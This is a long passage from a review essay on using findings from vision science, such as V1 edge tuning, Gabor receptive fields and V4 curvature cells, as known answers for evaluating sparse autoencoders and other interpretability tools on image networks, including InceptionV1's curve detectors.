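# Findings from Human Perception Science as Ground Truth for Interpretability Methods

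## Why interpretability methods need known answers, and how perception science might supply them

Interpretability research studies which properties of an input an artificial neural network represents and how the network uses them to produce an output. With many interpretability tools, a researcher supplies a large record of a network's internal activity and gets back a list of candidate features, which are properties of the input that the network may represent. For a network that processes images, the list may have tens of thousands of entries, and nobody has a list of the true features to check it against. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) state in *Structuring Sparsity* that the factors underlying a real network's activity are unobserved, so researchers can judge only indirectly whether a tool has recovered them.

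Vision science may offer a way around this. Psychologists and neuroscientists have spent decades measuring how people and animals perceive edges, depth, colour and shape, and some of their results are about as secure as any in psychology. If an image network represents the same things, such a result could serve as a reference finding, the expected answer in a known-answer test. The researcher runs the interpretability tool on the network and looks for the expected feature in the tool's list of features. Whether this works depends on how the tools produce their lists and on what the vision scientists measured.

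### Neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, which researchers call neurons by loose analogy with the brain. For a given input, each neuron computes one number, its activation. A layer's activations, listed in order, form a vector, or a point in the layer's activation space. A vision transformer, now the dominant design for image networks, cuts a picture into small square patches and computes one such vector per patch.

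The obvious way to look for features is to collect the images that most activate each neuron. Sometimes these images have something in common, but often they do not. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a neuron that responds to both cars and cats. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic, and listing them is a poor way to list features.

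The usual explanation is superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. In the standard model, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and an activation is the sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A space of 100 dimensions has room for only 100 mutually perpendicular directions. With more features than that, some directions must overlap, so reading off one feature also picks up a little of the others. This interference does limited harm as long as few features are present at once.

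Shi and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition. For example, two features in a two-neuron layer could lie along the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though the layer has no more features than neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a feature-discovery tool that tries to undo superposition. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few of them:

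x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here b is a fixed offset, the dᵢ are the directions in the dictionary, and each coefficient fᵢ gives the strength of a candidate feature. Nearly all the fᵢ are zero for any one activation. Training adjusts the dictionary to keep both the squared reconstruction error and a penalty on the coefficients small. In the simplest version, the penalty is the sum of the coefficients.

Suppose a layer with two neurons has the activation x = (3, 4), b = 0, and the dictionary holds two directions of length one, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Setting f₁ = 0 and f₂ = 5 reconstructs x exactly, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Both neurons are active, but in this decomposition the input contains only one feature, at strength 5. The example also shows interference, because the dot product of x with d₁ is 3 even though the first feature is absent. Anyone who used that dot product to detect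 the feature would wrongly conclude that it is present.

It also shows that an exact reconstruction doesn't establish which directions the network uses. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), with coefficients 3 and 4, reproduce x equally well, but the other description has a lower penalty, because 5 is less than 3 + 4. If the network had stored two separate properties, one on each axis, the lower-penalty description would be wrong. A real SAE learns a dictionary with a low average penalty across a very large number of activations. This rules out many wrong answers but doesn't guarantee that the dictionary is the network's own. The dictionaries are also long. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) uses one with 24,576 features.

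### Good scores without the right features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how often SAEs learn the wrong dictionary, using artificial activations built from features they had chosen themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added together about 20 at a time, with a few directions appearing often and most appearing rarely. Then they trained four kinds of SAE on the sums. All four accounted for about 71% of the variance, which is usually considered a respectable reconstruction. Three found only 7 to 9% of the true directions, almost all from among the most frequent. The best, which allows a fixed number of active coefficients per activation, found 43%. When the researchers made every direction equally frequent, that same SAE found 99.9% of them, while a closely related one found 3 out of 3,200.

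Korznikov and colleagues then compared ordinary SAEs with crippled ones on real language models, where no true list exists. They crippled the SAEs by freezing part of each at random values or by holding the directions near their random starting points. The crippled SAEs scored 0.87 on an automated measure of interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour. The SAEs whose directions were held near their starting points could still learn a fair amount, because each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees. Even so, a measure that barely separates the two groups is not enough to show that an SAE has found the right directions.

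Plausibility is not a reliable guide to correctness either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time returned "significant" brain regions because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. The paper collects similar results from interpretability, including SAEs that yield apparently meaningful features from transformers with random weights. A random network preserves some of the structure of its inputs, so those features may be real properties of the data, but they cannot be anything the network learned. The paper traces the deeper problem to non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit the same activity equally well and collecting more of the same activity will not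 decide between them.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the same point about SAEs in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, since SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a network's activity. They cite work in which SAEs trained from different random starting points learned different individual features, though these features occupied the same broader regions of activation space.

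In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found that the usual indirect measures for image networks, such as reconstruction error, sparsity and the overlap between directions, correlated neither with one another nor with a score they had checked in a user study. To compute that score, a language model reads captions of image patches, guesses what a feature stands for, and then predicts how active the feature will be on other patches. Chiaburu and colleagues take this result as support for evaluating interpretability tools against ground truth.

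### What vision scientists have measured

Psychophysics measures how judgments change as a physical stimulus varies. In one of the field's oldest results, from the nineteenth century, Ernst Heinrich Weber found that the smallest difference a person can notice between lifted weights is roughly proportional to the starting weight. Someone who can just tell 102 grams from 100 will need about 204 to notice a difference from 200. Vision scientists apply the same method to contrast, orientation, speed and much else. They usually look for a threshold, the stimulus value at which an observer reaches a fixed level of performance, often halfway between chance and perfect performance.

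Smith and Little (2018) argue in *Small is beautiful* that this sort of work has escaped the replication crisis in psychology, where about two-thirds of 100 attempted replications, most of them in social and cognitive psychology, failed. A vision scientist tests a few observers over a very large number of trials, controls the stimulus tightly, and often has a model that predicts a whole curve, whereas a social psychologist might predict only that one group will score higher than another. This is Smith and Little's reading of the field, and they give no comparable count of replications in vision science. But results like Weber's have lasted for more than a century, and the known answers used to test interpretability methods need to be that durable.

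Physiologists add findings about single cells. A cell's receptive field is the part of the visual scene where a stimulus can change the cell's response. For example, a cell might respond to a bar of light just left of where the animal is looking, but not to the same bar anywhere else. A tuning curve plots a cell's response against one property of the stimulus. The example cell in *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity* responds strongly to a bar tilted at 45 degrees. The tuning curve for tilt of such a cell is a hump that peaks at 45 degrees.

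A researcher can run the same procedure on a network instead of an animal by feeding it pictures of bars at every angle, recording the coefficient fᵢ of one candidate feature, and plotting that coefficient against the angle. Tuning curves are also specific, which makes them attractive as reference findings. On a list of 24,576 candidates, many might fit the label "diagonal lines", but far fewer will have a curve with its peak at the right angle and a hump of the right width.

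### Behaviour before mechanism

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), a group of neuroscientists, cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers, make a broader argument for bringing in perception science. They propose "multilevel interpretability", which borrows three levels of analysis from the vision scientist David Marr. They illustrate the levels with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the level of algorithm and representation, it might hold decimal digits and carry from one column to the next. At the level of implementation, it might be made of gears or silicon. They observe that interpretability researchers have concentrated on implementation, with some work on algorithms, and have paid least attention to what the system does and for what purpose.

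He and colleagues advise characterising a behaviour well before looking for the mechanism behind it. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow argued for this in 1961, remarking that a wing would be baffling to someone who did not know that birds fly. An example from He and colleagues is hearing. Behavioural experiments in the 1930s established that people locate a sound partly from the difference between its arrival times at the two ears. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a mechanism that fitted this finding, an array of nerve cells in which the position of the responding cell represents the time difference. Anatomists and physiologists then had something definite to look for. If researchers don't characterise a network's behaviour first, He and colleagues warn, they may simply assume that it behaves as a person would, and that assumption can keep them from finding its real mechanism.

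Some neuroscientists would work in the opposite order. He and colleagues discuss György Buzsáki's view that researchers should first document what neurons do and then ask what function they could serve. Buzsáki thinks researchers who start with familiar psychological terms such as "memory" tend to find simple, intuitive mechanisms and miss the surprising ones. This objection has some force against using human perception as an answer key, since the expected answers all come from a human vocabulary.

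Using a psychophysics finding in this kind of test also doesn't by itself satisfy the advice from He and colleagues. They ask researchers to characterise the behaviour of the system under study, but the finding characterises people. Researchers can use it to decide what to measure in a network and how, but they still have to measure the network.

### What a known-answer test assumes

Suppose a team expects an SAE to find a feature tuned to 45-degree edges in an image network. The expectation is sound only if animals or people have this tuning, the network shares it (the transfer assumption), and the SAE can recover it from a network that has it.

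Any of these assumptions can fail. Psychophysicists work with simple stimuli such as isolated lines and dots, and their results may not describe well how people see photographs, which most image networks learn from. The transfer assumption is less certain, because a network learns from different data than an animal does, under different pressures. Hu and colleagues raise the same issue for scientists who hope to learn about the world by studying networks. They point out that a network may rely on representations unlike the process that produced its training data, so correspondence needs separate evidence. Recovery can fail too, and experiments by Korznikov and colleagues show how often an SAE can miss features that are known to be present.

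When the expected feature fails to appear, the team knows only that at least one step in the chain failed. Suppose, for illustration, that the biological finding is certain, and that the team gives a 60% chance that the network shares the property and a 70% chance that the SAE would recover it if so. If the two are independent, the test will fail with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58. After a failure, the probability that the SAE would miss the feature even if it were present rises from 30% to about 52% (0.30 / 0.58), and the probability that the network never had the feature rises from 40% to about 69% (0.40 / 0.58). In this example, the failure casts more doubt on the team's assumption about the network than on the SAE it meant to test.

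The remedy is to test the network separately, either by running the perceptual experiment on it or by training a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression that tries to predict the property from the activations. If the property is clearly present, the SAE is more likely to be at fault. This test is still not conclusive. As Hu and colleagues stress, information may be readable from a network that doesn't use it, and omitting an unused by-product is arguably not a failure of the SAE.

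A pass can also mislead, because two errors may cancel. Suppose the network has no feature for 45-degree edges but has one for wire fencing. The SAE splits this feature badly and returns a direction whose strongest images all happen to contain diagonal lines. The team records a success even though the transfer assumption is false and the SAE has distorted the feature it found. How much a pass is worth depends largely on how specific the expected answer was. Testing for a full tuning curve would probably have exposed this false success.

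### Planted features and human ratings

The most common other way to obtain a known answer is to plant it, as Korznikov and colleagues did. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) makes this a standard benchmark. One version contains 16,384 random directions, and its main score pairs each direction the SAE has learned with its own true direction, then averages how well the pairs line up. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses these planted features to check whether commonly used measures track an SAE's real quality, which researchers can compute only for synthetic models. Fel and colleagues plant curved surfaces as well as single directions.

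Planting features makes the answer certain and removes the transfer assumption, but the designer has to decide beforehand what a feature looks like. If the artificial activations are sparse sums of directions, the test relies on the same picture of networks as the SAE, so passing shows only that the SAE works if that picture is right.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscience's own methods by applying popular techniques for analysing brain data to a classical microprocessor. They used a chip because nobody could tell whether the insights these techniques produced about a brain were correct. Engineers had designed the chip to compute, without neuroscience in mind, so its design did not favour any of the methods. Findings about perception are also independent of the interpretability methods they would test, but it is much less certain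 that they apply to the models being studied.

Human ratings of explanations are different from findings about human perception, though the researchers who collect them also use the term psychophysics. Klindt and colleagues describe an older design in which participants see nine images that strongly activate a neuron and nine that barely do, then choose which of two new images will also activate it strongly. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this design. When they replaced the strongly activating images with ones that carried almost no information about the feature, participants still chose correctly 60% of the time for one network, where guessing would give 50%, apparently because they could work out what the feature was not.

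Colin and colleagues asked people to click where they thought a feature was active in a new image, or to describe the feature in words. They analysed some 13,400 responses from 377 participants, covering SAE features from six vision transformers. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a network trained without labels, but were least accurate at locating them, scoring 71 on a scale where chance is 50. They scored 86 on the features of an ordinary supervised network of the same size.

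These experiments measure how well people understand a feature once the tool has proposed it. Each click is scored against a map of the feature's own activity on the image, so a high score shows that the feature is predictable, but not whether it belongs to the network or is an artefact of the SAE. With a reference finding, the correct answer comes instead from observers in a perception experiment, who judged bars of light or patches of colour, often decades before the network existed, and could not have fitted their responses to the features an SAE later proposed.

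## Oriented edges: sparse coding and the primary visual cortex

The oldest candidate for a reference finding comes from the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cerebral cortex to process signals from the eyes. *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962) describes how single cells in the cat's V1 respond to patterns of light. *Receptive Fields and Functional Architecture of Monkey Striate Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1968) reports recordings from lightly anaesthetised macaque and spider monkeys. Most of the monkeys' cells fell into the same classes as the cat's, but they had smaller receptive fields and were more sensitive to changes in orientation.

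The receptive field of a simple cell consists of elongated strips lying side by side. Light excites the cell in some strips and suppresses it in others, so a bar must have the right tilt and position to drive the cell strongly. A complex cell also prefers one tilt, but it responds to a bar almost anywhere in its receptive field. To explain this, Hubel and Wiesel proposed a hierarchy in which simple cells combine inputs whose receptive fields lie in a row, and complex cells combine simple cells that prefer the same tilt but differ in position (summarised in Ringach, 2004).

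### Gabor functions

Vision scientists usually describe a simple cell's receptive field with a Gabor function, which is a pattern of stripes that fades out with distance from its centre:

h(x, y) = A exp(−x²/2σₓ² − y²/2σᵧ²) cos(2πkx + φ)

Here x runs across the stripes and y runs along them, with the axes rotated to match the cell's preferred orientation. A sets the pattern's strength, and σₓ and σᵧ set how far it extends in each direction. The spatial frequency k is the number of stripe cycles per degree of visual angle, and the phase φ sets the position of the stripes. When φ = 0, the pattern is symmetric, with a bright strip between two darker ones, and matches a thin line. When φ = 90°, one side is bright and the other is dark, so the pattern matches an edge.

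Two Gabor functions that differ only by 90° in phase give a simple model of a complex cell. Bowren, Sanchez-Giraldo and Schwartz (2021), in *Inference via Sparse Coding in a Hierarchical Vision Model*, compute the cell's response as the square root of the sum of the two functions' squared responses. If a striped pattern shifts by an angle θ, the two functions' responses vary roughly as cos θ and sin θ. At 30° they are 0.87 and 0.5, and their squares sum to 1, so the cell's response is 1. The result is the same at any other angle, so the cell's response doesn't depend on the pattern's phase. Researchers can simulate both simple and complex cells this way, for example as controls in experiments on other features.

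### What sparse coding learned from photographs

Hubel and Wiesel's work left open why V1 should have cells like these. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, proposed that such cells describe natural scenes with few active units at a time. They modelled a small image patch I as a sum of patterns dᵢ from a dictionary, each with a coefficient aᵢ, and looked for the dictionary that minimised this cost:

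E = Σ (I − Σ aᵢdᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, summed over pixels. The second is a sparsity penalty, where σ is a scaling constant and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. One of the penalties they tried was S(x) = log(1 + x²). Like the penalty in an SAE, it favours using a single pattern over spreading the activity across several. With σ = 1, the coefficients (3, 4) give a penalty of log 10 + log 17, about 5.1, while (5, 0) gives log 26, about 3.3.

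Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the dictionary stays fixed and the coefficients adjust to the current patch until E stops falling. Each coefficient rises with the overlap between its pattern and the patch, falls when overlapping patterns are already active, and shrinks toward zero under the penalty. The second step changes the dictionary slightly, adding to each pattern a little of whatever the reconstruction missed while that pattern was active:

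Δdᵢ ∝ average of aᵢ(I − Î)

where Î is the reconstructed patch. If a diagonal streak is repeatedly missing when a pattern has a positive coefficient, the pattern gradually acquires the streak. Olshausen and Field also adjusted the patterns' lengths to keep the variance of the coefficients equal. Otherwise the algorithm could lower the penalty just by making the patterns larger and the coefficients smaller.

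They first ran known-answer tests on artificial images built from sparse combinations of single pixels, of gratings, or of overlapping Gabor functions, and the algorithm recovered the components each time. Then they trained 192 patterns on 16 × 16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, using about 400,000 patch presentations. The patterns started out random. Nearly all of them ended up confined to a small part of the patch, with a definite orientation and a preferred spatial frequency, even though the cost function has no term for edges or orientation.

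Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method for summarising correlated data, gives a very different result on natural images. It finds mutually perpendicular patterns that capture as much variance as possible. Olshausen and Field found that these patterns spread across the whole patch and mostly resemble no known cortical receptive field. The first few look oriented, but edges don't cause this, because Olshausen and Field obtained identical-looking patterns from edge-free noise with the same amount of each spatial frequency as natural images.

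PCA fails because it uses only correlations between pairs of pixels. Olshausen and Field explain in a companion paper, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996), that describing a line or edge requires the joint statistics of at least three points. They demonstrated this with a picture of squiggly lines. When they synthesised a new picture that matched the statistics of all pixel pairs up to eight pixels apart, the lines disappeared. When they instead matched the joint statistics of 3 × 3 blocks, the lines came back, even though the blocks covered a much smaller area.

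### Comparisons with recorded cells

At first, the learned patterns only approximately resembled simple cells. Olshausen and Field reported an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of spatial frequency), compared with about 1.5 for simple cells, and a length-to-width ratio of 1.3, compared with about 2. They called these values reasonably similar.

*Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells* (van Hateren and van der Schaaf, 1998) made a more thorough comparison, applying independent component analysis (ICA) to patches from 4,212 photographs and comparing the resulting filters with published recordings from macaques. ICA, a method related to sparse coding, looks for filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible. *The 'Independent Components' of natural scenes are edge filters* (Bell and Sejnowski, 1997) had already shown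 that ICA also produces edge filters.

The ICA filters and the simple cells had statistically indistinguishable distributions of spatial-frequency bandwidth, orientation bandwidth, length and length-to-width ratio. This is limited evidence of a match, because the researchers allowed for the large variation between sets of photographs and rescaled the filters' lengths to fit before comparing the shapes of the distributions. The preferred spatial frequencies clearly did not match. Simple cells cover a wide range of scales, while the ICA filters clustered near the finest scale the pixel grid allowed.

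They also found an excess of horizontal and vertical filters. The excess persisted when they rotated every patch by a random angle, so much of it came from the square pixel grid rather than from horizons and tree trunks in the scenes.

Comparing whole receptive-field shapes revealed a larger discrepancy. Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, showed macaques a rapid sequence of gratings and reconstructed each cell's receptive field from its responses. He discarded 37 of 107 measurements, largely to avoid errors from eye movements, and fitted Gabor functions to the remaining 70. For each cell he calculated σₓk and σᵧk, which measure the receptive field's size in stripe cycles. Small values mean that the field fades out before completing a full cycle, leaving a blob with little preference for orientation. A large σₓk means that the field contains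 several parallel stripes.

The receptive fields of the macaque cells ranged from blobs to elongated shapes with several stripes. The filters from ICA and sparse coding generally had too many stripes, and neither method produced a significant number of blobs. The ICA filters were also nearly all the same shape apart from their position, tilt and size. The predicted shapes depend on the choice of photographs, the preprocessing and the algorithm. Ringach thought researchers had not explored these choices enough, so he did not conclude that sparse coding was wrong as a theory of V1. He published his measurements as a benchmark for later models.

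Rehn and Sommer (2006), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, came much closer by changing the penalty. Olshausen and Field's penalty grows smoothly with the size of each coefficient. Rehn and Sommer instead charged a fixed price θ for every active unit, however strongly it responded:

E = ½ Σ (I − Î)² + θ × (number of active units)

Activating a unit at strength a can reduce the first term by at most a²/2, so it is worthwhile only if |a| exceeds √(2θ). This threshold is about 0.79 at θ = 0.31, the value used for the comparison with macaques. It removes weak responses and leaves few units active for each patch. After training on natural images, the model had blob-shaped and many-striped receptive fields as well as ordinary edge detectors, and its distribution of shapes was close to the macaque data.

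But Rehn and Sommer chose θ by trying values across several orders of magnitude and keeping the one whose receptive fields best matched the biological data. The match is therefore partly a result of tuning, although the original sparse-coding model had the same advantage and still failed to produce the full range of shapes. Rehn and Sommer report that finer tuning made little difference in spot checks.

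Designers of SAEs face a similar choice of penalty. Some SAEs penalise the sum of the coefficients, while others limit how many can be active. If the choice of penalty changes which shapes sparse coding learns from the same photographs, it may also change which features an SAE learns from the same network.

### Phase invariance and features with more than one direction

Sparse coding and ICA, as described so far, account only for simple cells. *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images* (Hyvärinen and Hoyer, 2000) extended ICA to complex cells with independent subspace analysis. This method sorts the filters into small groups, each spanning a subspace, and measures a group's activity by the length of the image's projection onto that subspace. For two perpendicular filters of length one, this length is the square root of the sum of their squared outputs,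 as in the complex-cell model. The method makes these lengths, rather than the individual filter outputs, as independent of one another as possible. The resulting features were insensitive to phase and small shifts, much as complex cells are.

In this method the feature is the whole subspace, and no single direction in it has a special role. Fel and colleagues treat independent subspace analysis as a precedent for tools that group dictionary directions into blocks. In their test with planted curved surfaces, block-based tools accounted for 93 to 97% of the variance of each planted factor, while a standard SAE accounted for about 53% because it spread each factor over many directions.

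A team using complex cells as a reference finding would therefore need to know what form of the feature to expect. If a layer contains only simple-cell-like units, a phase-invariant feature occupies a plane, and an ordinary SAE is likely to split it. A later layer may already have combined those units into one number, in which case a single direction is enough.

### Why the match with cortex is not an independent test

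SAEs descend directly from this work. Fel and colleagues describe them as an instance of sparse dictionary learning, the field that grew out of Olshausen and Field's algorithm. An SAE's loss function has the same two parts as that algorithm's. The main differences are that an SAE computes its coefficients in one pass through a trained encoder instead of optimising them for each input, and that it analyses a network's activations instead of pixels.

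Sparse coding is well regarded largely because its results resemble V1. Earlier methods based on PCA did not produce filters like those of simple cells, and Rehn and Sommer revised the sparsity penalty when the original version missed some of the filter shapes found in V1. If researchers favour a family of methods partly because it produces oriented edges from natural images, they learn little when another method in the family does the same.

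Olshausen and Field trained their sparse coding algorithm on natural images and used no brain recordings. It learned filters like those in V1, which is a good reason to think that V1 may use a similar code. Researchers want an SAE to recover the features another system uses from that system's activity, but this result did not show that sparse coding can do that.

A small calculation shows how the two claims can come apart. Suppose the first layer of a network multiplies each image patch by a fixed matrix W, as a vision transformer's first step does, so that the activation is x = WI. If the patch has a sparse description I ≈ Σ aᵢdᵢ, then

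x ≈ Σ aᵢ(Wdᵢ)

The activation has a sparse description with the same coefficients, whatever the values in W. An SAE trained on these activations might well find that description, and some of its coefficients would then have sharply peaked orientation tuning curves. This could happen even with a random W, so a team would at least have to run the same SAE on an untrained copy of the network before attributing the edges to the network.

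### Edges emerge from many methods

Even without the shared ancestry, edges would be a weak test, because so many procedures produce them. *Natural Image Coding in V1* (Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge, 2009) reports that orientation selectivity emerges in a large variety of statistical models of images, though not from PCA. Rehn and Sommer list several other methods that produce filters like those of simple cells, including some that look for features that change slowly over time.

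*Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle* (2016) offers an explanation for why different methods learn oriented receptive fields from natural images. In Hebbian learning, a connection strengthens when the units at both ends are active together. The paper shows that sparse coding, ICA and certain models of plastic neural networks are all forms of nonlinear Hebbian learning, and that a broad class of such rules produces these receptive fields. Agreement among these methods is therefore much less impressive than agreement among unrelated methods would be. Olshausen and Field themselves thought their result unsurprising, since natural images contain localised, oriented structures.

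Perrinet (2015), in *Sparse models for Computer Vision*, cautions that the form of the sparsity penalty strongly affects whether edge-like receptive fields emerge, and that it needs proper tuning. A researcher who knows what the filters should look like can tune the penalty until they appear, which makes their appearance even less informative.

Most trained image networks also have edge filters in their early layers, and Bowren and colleagues cite several studies in which networks trained to classify images captured the responses of cells in early visual cortex. The transfer assumption is therefore safer here than for almost any other finding about perception. Recovering edges is a useful minimum requirement for an interpretability method, but meeting it shows little more than that the method is not as limited as PCA.

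Ringach's distribution of shapes is a stricter test, and it distinguished between methods that all produced edges. But it describes 70 macaque cells, and an image network has no obvious reason to contain the same proportion of blobs. A tool could therefore recover the network's features perfectly and still not match the macaque distribution.

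## Curve detectors in InceptionV1

By 2020, researchers widely agreed that image networks contain edge detectors, but many doubted that units deeper in a network respond to anything a person could name. Curve detectors fall between these two cases, and Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used them in *Zoom In* as their first example of an understandable feature. They studied InceptionV1, a 2014 convolutional network that sorts photographs into categories. A convolutional network applies the same neurons at every position in the image.

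Physiologists had already found cells tuned for curvature in the visual cortex of monkeys, so curves seem well suited to a known-answer test based on vision science. Researchers have since analysed InceptionV1's curve detectors as single neurons, as SAE features and as a newer kind of feature with several directions.

### Curvature tuning in monkey area V4

Area V4 lies between V1 and the inferotemporal cortex, where some cells respond to whole objects such as faces and hands. *Neural basis of shape representation in the primate brain* (Pasupathy, 2006) reviews a series of experiments on V4 that Pasupathy ran with the neuroscientist Charles Connor. Human psychophysics was one reason to look for curvature tuning in V4. For example, people find a curved target among straight ones faster than a straight target among curved ones.

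The first experiment, published in 1999, tested 152 cells with isolated angles, curves and straight edges. Most of the shapes pointed in one of eight directions. About a third of the cells showed strong, systematic tuning. One cell responded best to sharp angles pointing in a particular range of directions, and another to smooth curves. Edge tuning could not explain the first cell's responses, because many stimuli barely affected it even though they contained edges at the same orientations as the most effective stimuli.

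Pasupathy and Connor (2001), in *Shape Representation in Area V4*, then used 366 closed shapes made by combining convex and concave pieces of outline. They report on 109 cells in two rhesus monkeys. Every cell responded to a wide variety of shapes, but for most cells the effective shapes shared a feature at one position. One cell responded strongly to crescents, triangles and teardrops, as long as they had a convex projection near the bottom left.

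To capture this, they described each piece p of an outline by its curvature cₚ and its angular position aₚ around the shape's centre, and modelled the cell's response as

r = maxₚ k exp(−(cₚ − μ_c)²/2σ_c²) exp(−(aₚ − μ_a)²/2σ_a²)

Here μ_c and μ_a are the cell's preferred curvature and position, σ_c and σ_a set its tolerance for other values, and k is its maximum response. Curvature runs from −1 for a sharp notch through 0 for a straight edge to 1 for a sharp point. If a cell has μ_c = 1 and σ_c = 0.25, then at its preferred position a sharp point produces the full response, a medium curve (0.75) produces 61% of it, and a broad curve (0.2) less than 1%. Because the model takes the maximum over all pieces, the rest of the outline has no effect. These functions fitted the recorded responses much better than functions of edge orientation or of the shape's long axis.

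Pasupathy and Connor isolated 409 V4 neurons and selected 222 that responded to curves, angles, ellipses or stars in preliminary tests, often passing over cells that seemed sensitive only to the orientation of a bar. Because this sample was not representative, their result establishes that V4 contains curvature-tuned cells, but not that most V4 cells are curvature-tuned. Pasupathy says that V4 also encodes other important dimensions of shape. *Curvature-processing domains in primate V4* (Tang, Song and colleagues, 2020) used optical imaging to find patches less than a millimetre across whose neurons preferred curved contours to straight ones. Even within these patches, neighbouring neurons differed considerably in their shape tuning. *Representation of Natural Contours by a Neural Population in Monkey V4* uses contours from natural images instead of artificial shapes, and treats curvature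 as one of four properties, alongside closure, symmetry and orientation.

### Ten neurons in InceptionV1

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. They report that each neuron responds most strongly to curves facing in one direction and less and less as the curve turns away from it. Colour, brightness and texture have little effect on the response, and the ten neurons together cover all orientations. Curves, unlike straight lines, have orientations spanning a full 360°, because an arc that bulges upward is different from one that bulges downward.

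Their first evidence came from feature visualisation, which adjusts an image step by step to increase a neuron's activation. For the curve neurons, this always produced images of curves. They also examined photographs: one researcher sorted more than 800 images into four groups, including "curve" and "unrelated image", without seeing how strongly neuron 379 had responded to each. The images with the strongest responses reliably showed curves.

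The weaker responses were harder to interpret. Neuron 379 is active on only 11% of inputs, usually weakly, and many of the images that activated it had no curve the labeller could see. When Cammarata and colleagues weighted each image by its activation, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's expected output. They attribute much of the rest to labelling errors, since the labeller began to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves. They used visualisations of the neuron's inputs to find subtle curves that the labels had missed. They may well be right, but this means using the network's activity to correct the human judgments that were supposed to check it.

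Cammarata and colleagues got cleaner results with artificial stimuli. They drew arcs at many orientations and radii, following experiments on curve-selective cells in animals. The best arcs raised a neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Sharp angles produced weaker responses, which grew stronger as the corners became rounder. Barely visible changes to an arc could also shift the activation by several standard deviations.

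To compare all the curve detectors, Cammarata and colleagues introduced the radial tuning curve, which plots orientation around a circle and response as distance from the centre. Each neuron appears as a petal. The ten petals left two large gaps at the top of the plot and smaller ones at the bottom. The researchers suggested that "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two different orientations, help to fill these gaps.

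### Reading the detector from the weights

A neuron in a network computes a weighted sum of activity in the previous layer, so researchers can inspect how a curve detector is built. Olah and colleagues inspected the detectors in mixed3b, which receive input from simpler curve detectors one layer earlier. The connection from an early detector to a later one is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. When both detectors have similar orientations, the positive weights lie along an arc. The later neuron is therefore most active when several small curves line up as tangents to a larger one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation from one curve detector to the next.

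Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tested this explanation by building a network from scratch, using the core ideas of the algorithm they had read from the weights. Its artificial curve neurons responded to synthetic curves much as InceptionV1's did, across a range of radii and orientations. This is stronger evidence than a tuning curve because it accounts for how the neurons produce their responses. Vision scientists had nothing comparable for V4 in 2001, when Pasupathy and Connor wrote that nobody yet understood how the brain turns local orientation signals into selectivity for complex objects.

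InceptionV1's curve detectors also match the monkey cells only loosely. Pasupathy and Connor's cells are tuned for how sharply an outline bends and where the bend lies on the object, whereas the curve detectors respond to curves with a wide range of radii and are tuned mainly for the direction a curve faces. The 1999 experiment is a closer parallel because it presented single curves and angles pointing in different directions, but its results don't predict how many curve detectors a network layer should have or where their tuning curves should peak.

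Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair provide more general support for the transfer assumption in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*. They examined single units in an image-classification network as a physiologist would examine cells, and found many that were selective for the curvature of a boundary, even when the shape moved. Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, though they call their evidence across networks anecdotal.

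### Sparse autoencoders fill the gaps

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) was the first paper to test SAEs on this family. InceptionV1 divides mixed3b into parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and Gorton trained the SAE only on the 5 × 5 branch, where earlier work had found most of the curve detectors. The dictionary had eight times as many directions as the branch had neurons. Gorton sampled activations from ten positions in each training image, favouring positions with strong activity because backgrounds produce very little, and trained the SAE on 5 billion activations in total.

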